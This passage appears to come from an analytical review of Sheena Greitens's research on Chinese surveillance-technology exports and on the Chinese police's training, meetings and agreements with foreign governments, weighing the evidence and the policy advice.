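| 2017 | 7,434 | +50% |
| 2018 | 7,128 | −4% |

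Crime in Nairobi had started falling before the cameras arrived, and by 2017 it was higher than in 2014. This seriously undermines Huawei's success story, which the company had removed from its website by early 2021. The figures don't prove that the system failed, because there is no comparable city to show what the crime rate would have been without it. More cameras might also lead the police to record more crimes. Greitens was cautious about blaming the project for the fall in Kenya's freedom scores, because the decline began before the project and the illiberal choices of Kenya's leaders could explain both the decline and the surveillance.

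In Myanmar, the Mandalay regional government ordered facial-recognition cameras from Huawei in 2019, and the capital launched a 355-camera system in December 2020. Two months later the army seized power and suspended legal limits on searches, detention and warrantless surveillance. Greitens concluded that such systems may not turn a democracy into a dictatorship, but help leaders who have already chosen repression. She went further, judging that the platforms appeared better at aiding repressive governments than at controlling crime. Myanmar offers limited evidence for this because, as she acknowledged, it was too early to assess the new platforms, and many of the tools she listed in the crackdown were different, including phone-decryption technology and Israeli drones.

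Carter and Carter tested more broadly how Huawei projects affect repression. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate how repression would have developed without it. They checked that the estimate matched actual repression in the years before the project, and treated any later difference as the project's effect. They analyzed autocracies and democracies separately, using experts' ratings of four kinds of digital repression.

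In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased, each by 20–25% of the average difference between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online content rose by about 10% of that difference. Other Chinese transfers, such as aid and weapons, had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that the experts simply assumed the worst of China's partners.

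Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. This part of the result is less secure because their estimates for social media monitoring in democracies were half to three-quarters as large as those for autocracies, though none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The results support Greitens's view that the effect depends on who is in power, but the study doesn't directly test the platforms she counted. Its Huawei projects include phone networks and training courses, and its outcomes concern the internet, not street policing. The study also doesn't cover crime, so much of the evidence on that question still comes from her Nairobi figures.

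Beraja and colleagues found that when autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, the quality of their elections and other institutions tended to decline. They found no such decline in election quality in mature democracies that bought it. As in Kenya, a government that is tightening control may buy the technology as one measure among many, so the decline could have happened without it.

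Greitens was more definite in her 2025 testimony, saying that Chinese digital surveillance had strengthened political control in North Korea, Iran and Russia, all early adopters. Huawei helped build a North Korean mobile network that can monitor its users, and an American indictment alleged that Huawei equipment helped Iran identify and detain protesters in 2009. A monitored phone network does not meet her 2020 definition of a platform, so these examples are evidence about Chinese surveillance technology in general more than about platforms. Later that year she, Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein published the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports*, a report on surveillance exports and other Chinese means of political control.

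### Where does AI enter her analysis?

Greitens treats AI as one component of these systems. She defines a platform by its integration of data, and facial recognition is only one possible input. She therefore distinguished her count from studies of "AI surveillance", which included cameras that weren't connected to a wider system. According to Greitens, officials within China are learning to use the platforms' predictive analytics to identify threats.

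The Wilson essay also describes Huawei executives promoting AI to African mayors in 2019. They spoke of "the artificial intelligence behind" the camera, which they said could recognise a person's clothes, brand of shoes and way of walking. Greitens reports this as a sales pitch and does not vouch for it.

She is also concerned that foreign data could help Chinese researchers improve their algorithms, which China might then use for domestic control and military competition. She noted in 2020 that specialists disagreed about whether this was technically feasible.

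### What does she advise governments to do?

Greitens bases her advice to the United States on her finding that many buyers have their own reasons for choosing Chinese surveillance technology. She argued in 2020 that a single warning about China would not persuade a mayor whose voters want less crime. Mayors, governors and local police chiefs often make the decision, and they may know little about national security. They also face elections, which makes China's closed, ready-made systems attractive because cities can get them running sooner. She therefore wanted American diplomats to speak to local officials about local problems and adapt the message to each country.

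They would also need to offer an alternative. In Latin America, for example, Washington was asking governments to cut crime and drug trafficking while discouraging them from buying the systems they expected to help. Greitens recommended developing affordable alternatives compatible with democracy and addressing the problems that make surveillance attractive. Her Nairobi figures give diplomats a good argument against Huawei's promises, but they also raise the question of whether a Western platform would reduce crime any better. An alternative aimed at crime is also unlikely to win over a government that is buying surveillance to contain protest.

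She proposed legal and technical safeguards for countries that already have Chinese systems, because very few had removed a platform completely. Malta had responded to public concern by promising to store its data in the country and deny Huawei direct access. Such rules are most useful where courts, legislators or journalists can enforce them. This fits Carter and Carter's finding that an independent press, the rule of law and an active civil society seemed to protect democracies from digital repression.

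She also urged Washington to compete over technical standards, the specifications that companies and governments agree on for new products. By late 2019 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had received nearly all its proposals on facial recognition from China and adopted over half of them. Standards that suit Chinese companies make their products easier to sell, and each government that buys them gains a reason to support those standards. Greitens thought it unrealistic to shut China out. She wanted the United States to decide which bodies should set which rules, and to work with allies such as the European Union on standards that protect privacy and civil liberties.

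## What does she say Chinese police and security agencies are doing abroad?

Greitens sees surveillance exports as part of a larger change in Chinese foreign policy. Police and intelligence agencies that once worked mainly inside China now meet foreign governments, train their officers and sign agreements with them. She attributes the change to the Communist Party's concern for regime security, which means protecting a ruling party's or leader's hold on power, as distinct from defending the country. Her unfinished third book is on the same subject.

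### From protecting the party to policing abroad

Greitens's argument starts with the "comprehensive national security concept", which Xi Jinping introduced in April 2014. Xi described political security as the foundation of national security, and international security as a support for it. In her February 2025 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Greitens said the concept aims to preserve China's socialist system, the party's authority and Xi's leadership of the party. She said foreign policy plays a supporting role, citing Chen Xiangyang, the head of a research institute affiliated with China's intelligence ministry, who calls external work "auxiliary" to internal work.

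If the main threats are unrest at home and foreign attempts to encourage it, police and intelligence agencies matter more than they would in a policy built around war. In 2017 Xi told these agencies to adopt a "global vision". Greitens wrote in *China's Use of Nontraditional Strategic Landpower in Asia* (2024), an article for the Army War College's journal, that their activity abroad had increased steadily since 2017.

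The most active agency is the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's main domestic police ministry. A party body, the Central Political-Legal Commission, oversees it along with the intelligence ministry, the courts and the prosecutors. In April 2022 Xi announced the Global Security Initiative, a programme for promoting China's approach to security that provides a diplomatic framework for these agencies' foreign work. By June 2025, 113 countries had publicly supported it, according to *A New World Cop on the Beat?* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz 2025), the first of three papers on Chinese policing abroad that Greitens has co-written for the Carnegie Endowment.

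Greitens told the commission that Beijing gains from friendly police forces, which can protect Chinese citizens and companies but also help China monitor or intimidate its critics abroad. She said Chinese officials also learn what their partners fear. They gain influence inside foreign security services too, and could later use it to apply pressure. In her view, shared fears also draw China closer to Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose leaders all see the United States as a threat to their hold on power as well as to their countries.

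Much of the evidence about motives comes from official doctrine and from Chinese scholars, who have good reason to present whatever the police ministry does as carrying out Xi's ideas. The Carnegie papers add records of what the agencies have done.

### Meetings with foreign officials

For the 2025 paper on diplomacy, Greitens and her co-authors used official announcements and news reports to list the foreign meetings of China's top internal security officials from mid-2022 to mid-2025. They found 321 interactions with foreign counterparts at 227 events, and the MPS conducted 267 of the interactions. The total included 201 bilateral meetings with officials from 69 countries. South-East Asia accounted for 27% of these meetings, Africa came second, and Central Asia had about 10%.

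The intelligence ministry appears only six times, including two meetings with the director of the CIA. Intelligence ministries seldom need to announce their meetings, so the low count is a poor measure of how active this one is.

In 2023 the Chinese military made or hosted about 25 senior-level visits, while the police minister, Wang Xiaohong, alone had at least 40 engagements with senior foreign counterparts. The two figures aren't quite comparable, but they support the complaint by Greitens and her co-authors that analysts who watch only the military miss a good deal. Police diplomacy had almost stopped during the pandemic, and the data begin as China was reopening, so they can't show whether there is more of it now than in 2019.

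Many of the meetings take place around an annual forum in the port city of Lianyungang. The MPS started the forum in 2015 with 12 Eurasian countries to help protect projects under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and relaunched it in 2022 as the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum. The organisers claimed more than 2,100 participants in 2024, and MPS leaders held 49 high-level meetings around that year's session. At an accompanying trade show, 45 Chinese companies displayed surveillance and other police technology.

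Greitens and colleagues think smaller meetings linked to the forum let China set the terms of discussion in new areas, such as the use of AI in law enforcement. The organisers do not publish the resulting documents, so it is hard to tell whether anyone acts on them. The forum met again in September 2026, when foreign officials praised China's role to the state newspaper Global Times (*Foreign officials highlight China's growing role in global public security cooperation*, 2026).

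### Training foreign police

Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *China's Foreign Police Training*, counted 863 training events that Chinese institutions provided to foreign police and other internal security forces between 2000 and 2025. More than 550 had not appeared in earlier research. Officers from at least 138 countries took part, with the heaviest concentration among China's neighbours. The number of events per year rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, fell sharply during the pandemic and has only partly recovered since, according to public records.

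The team included only events that it could verify and in which a Chinese state body gave the training. It left out courses run by companies such as Huawei, most joint patrols, and visits without a stated training purpose. A typical course brings 10 to 30 officers from one country to a Chinese police college for a few weeks. It opens with lectures on China and its police system, and trainees often receive a collection of Xi's speeches.

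| Main subject | Events found | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| General capacity building | 246 | 103 |
| Crime, more than half of it drugs | 172 | 77 |
| Tactics, forensics and other skills | 132 | 77 |
| Counterterrorism | 77 | 47 |
| Protecting events and infrastructure | 65 | 32 |
| Immigration and borders | 57 | 59 |
| Public order and regime security | 53 | 32 |
| International police cooperation | 41 | 76 |

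Only about 6% of the events fall under public order and regime security, and a few of those deal with epidemics or natural disasters. But courses in other categories can also serve regime security. In 2024 Xinjiang Police College taught Pakistani officers about China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang", the policy Greitens had studied in her 2020 article. China's paramilitary police taught sniper shooting and riot control to Cuba's Black Berets, a unit notorious for suppressing dissent. The MPS trained hundreds of members of the Central African Republic's presidential guard in skills that included interrogation.

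These cases show that China is willing to train forces that keep rulers in power. But they are a small part of the total, and the 138 countries also include Australia and Western European states, which mostly sent one or two officers at a time to learn Chinese.

Greitens and her co-authors treat their figures as a lower bound. They verified 12,024 trainees and estimated a total of a little over 20,000 by applying the average class size to events with no reported attendance. The MPS has never published totals. Two writers at a Chinese police university said the country had trained over 15,000 foreign officers by February 2017, but the dataset includes only 4,118 by then. Wang claimed 2,700 for the year to September 2024, and the team could confirm about a third of them.

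Chinese institutions are either missing their leaders' targets or not disclosing many courses. In 2022, an instructor at Xinjiang Police College recommended confidentiality rules because critics abroad might seize on sensitive lessons, which gives some support to the second possibility. If the most sensitive courses are the most likely to be kept secret, the share devoted to regime security is probably higher than 6%.

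### Agreements with foreign police

*China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) identifies 205 agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security signed between 2006 and 2025. Of these, 170 were bilateral agreements with a total of 61 countries, and South-East Asian countries signed 64 of them. The other 35 were multilateral, and 24 of those came through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia and most of Central Asia.

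The researchers coded each bilateral agreement by topic, using its title, official descriptions, news reports and, where available, the full text. Most covered several topics. Transnational crime appeared in 69, drugs in 61, counterterrorism in 57 and building up police forces in 52, while 27 had no stated topic. Over a quarter of the agreements are "meeting minutes", none of which is public in full, so the coding often relies on what the governments chose to announce.

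The number of agreements is a poor guide to how closely two police forces work together. Vietnam has the most partly because it holds an annual crime meeting with the MPS and signs minutes each time. The United States is in the top five and signed five memorandums in 2006 alone, on subjects including drugs and immigration. Russia signed fewer after 2015, but the authors suggest a more senior party official may have taken over the relationship. Italy's 2015 agreement on joint patrols is now defunct.

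Chinese sources claimed in 2023 that China had more than 400 law enforcement agreements with 110 countries. That total includes agreements between governments as well as between ministries, and may include some from before 2006. For 2008 to 2018, the Ministry of Public Security's annual figures add up to 126 agreements, close to the 122 in the dataset.

The dates fit Greitens's broader argument less well. Signings peaked at 23 in 2010, before Xi came to power, and the topics have not clearly changed over time. Since the launch of the Global Security Initiative, the MPS has signed bilateral agreements with 18 countries, but only five were new partners. Greitens and her co-authors argued in 2025 that the initiative is more than "old wine in new bottles". The relaunched forum and new regional meetings of police ministers support that argument, but the agreements do not, and the recorded boom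 in training came before the initiative. Xi seems to have expanded a practice he inherited and given it a new justification.

### Do the courses and agreements change policing?

None of the three datasets measures what police do afterwards. Officers may ignore what a course teaches, and governments may never use an agreement. As with surveillance technology, a government may ask for Chinese training because it is already planning a crackdown, so an increase in violence after the training would not prove that the training caused it.

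Greitens and colleagues accept that the effect on recipient countries is "largely unknown", but they write that Chinese help has already added to the repressive capacity of some authoritarian forces. That claim is reasonable if it means that units such as the Black Berets learned new skills, though it doesn't show how the units used those skills.

The Pacific islands are a good place to look for effects because several have no army and their police forces are small. In 2025 a Chinese police team spent 190 days in Solomon Islands. According to Chinese sources, it visited over 70 communities and promoted the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era model of community policing and social control. In Samoa, China built a police academy that opened in 2024, and Tatlow reports that Chinese diplomats urged the academy to work with a training centre for Pacific police in Fujian province.

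Comolli and Thorley (2026) studied the region independently in *Policing Partnerships in the Pacific*. According to Fiji Global News's (2026) account of their findings, Chinese officers have moved from training to operational work alongside local police in several countries, but China has not displaced Australia and New Zealand. These findings are better evidence of a Chinese presence than a list of training courses, but they don't show whether islanders are safer or less free.

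The evidence from Africa is mostly warnings. David Shinn, a professor at George Washington University, told ADF Magazine that China's willingness to overlook how police use their power can encourage corruption.

### Security hybridization and Vietnam

A growing number of countries take security help from both the United States and China, a practice Greitens and Isaac Kardon call "security hybridization." Their examples include Hungary and the United Arab Emirates. The United States is good at helping a country defend itself against other states but weak at helping a government control its own territory and people. China's strengths are the reverse, so a government has reason to accept help from both.

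Vietnam is one example. Greitens and Kardon summed up its position in the title of a January 2025 *Foreign Policy* article, *Vietnam Wants US Help at Sea, and Chinese Help at Home*. When Xi visited in December 2023, the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on security and intelligence to protect their regimes. They named the dangers as separatism, "peaceful evolution" away from communist rule, and "colour revolutions", popular uprisings that they often blame on American influence.

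Greitens sees two risks for the United States. If it counts only Chinese soldiers and bases, it may overestimate its leverage over Vietnam, whose government relies on China for help with internal security and cares about that at least as much as maritime defence. The United States and China may also build up different parts of a country's security forces until those parts become rivals, which could destabilise the country. Her 2016 book describes rulers who divide their forces deliberately to prevent coups, but in this case foreign aid could divide them without the ruler having planned it.

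She gave the commission no example of a country where this had happened. In Vietnam, the Communist Party controls both the army and the police, which may make such a rivalry less likely. The danger seems greater where a weak government depends on foreign money for most of its forces.

### Does China export its model?

Greitens says China exports tools of authoritarian control where this helps keep the party secure, but will not impose a single model where that would be unnecessary or counterproductive. A government can take a Chinese course on riot control without copying one-party rule. But she thinks Beijing wants to change what other countries regard as normal. In a 2025 analysis for the *Financial Times*, quoted in the Strauss Center's *China Sells Its 'Peaceful China' Security Strategy to the World* (2025), she wrote that showing off Chinese methods lets Beijing present its surveillance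 state as "a public security good".

Some campaigners see a more deliberate export of China's system. The International Campaign for Tibet's *China's "Stability" Norm Entrepreneurship* describes Tibet as a testing ground for methods such as grid management and mass DNA collection. *How the CCP Is Exporting Its Anti-Cult Surveillance Grid to 91 Countries* (Introvigne, 2026) covers a report that found nearly 1,250 liaison points abroad and accuses them of watching the diaspora, harassing dissidents and targeting banned religious groups. If the report is right, China is extending its control over its own critics, which is serious but different from persuading other governments to police their citizens in the Chinese way.

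Other analysts emphasize economic motives more. Umarov (2026), in *A New World Police*, argues that China had put as much as $160 billion into Belt and Road countries and needed to protect it. Aircraft carriers can't protect Chinese gold miners in a dispute with their neighbours, so Beijing turned to police work. The origin of the Lianyungang forum supports his argument. Only 31 of the 170 bilateral MPS agreements mention Chinese interests abroad, but this count understates the motive because Chinese embassies also sign agreements to protect particular sites. There are about 40 of these in Africa, according to a report cited by Zhuang and her co-authors.

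Local demand also matters. China seems to adapt its police training to each region's problems, concentrating on terrorism in Central Asia and on crime in South-East Asia. These problems affect China too, since scam gangs that fled a Chinese crackdown now operate from across the border. Governments can also refuse Chinese training. In 2022, Fiji and Micronesia led Pacific countries in rejecting a regional pact that included it. China then pursued police cooperation through regular ministerial meetings and deals with individual countries, and Fiji co-chaired one of the meetings in 2024.

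This record fits Greitens's view better than the idea of a single exported model. It is weaker evidence that regime security is the main motive. Safer investments, fewer scams and a better image for Chinese police would all help the party, so almost any police programme could count as evidence for her explanation. Cases in which China accepted a commercial or diplomatic loss to protect the party's hold on power would be the best evidence.

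### What does she want the United States to do?

Greitens told the commission that Washington must "fundamentally reconsider" how its agencies organise, target and fund security assistance around the world. She wants American assessments to include China's police and intelligence work. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power had only four sentences on police cooperation, with three examples, all from the Pacific.

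As with surveillance exports, she wants the response to depend on why a government turned to China. Governments that want safer streets often choose China because its help is quick, cheap and relevant, while help from the United States and its allies is slower and often piecemeal. Her advice is most useful for dealing with these governments, although she did not say which American agency should lead or where the money should come from. More American police aid would also be risky, since a government could use better-trained officers against its opponents whichever country trained them.
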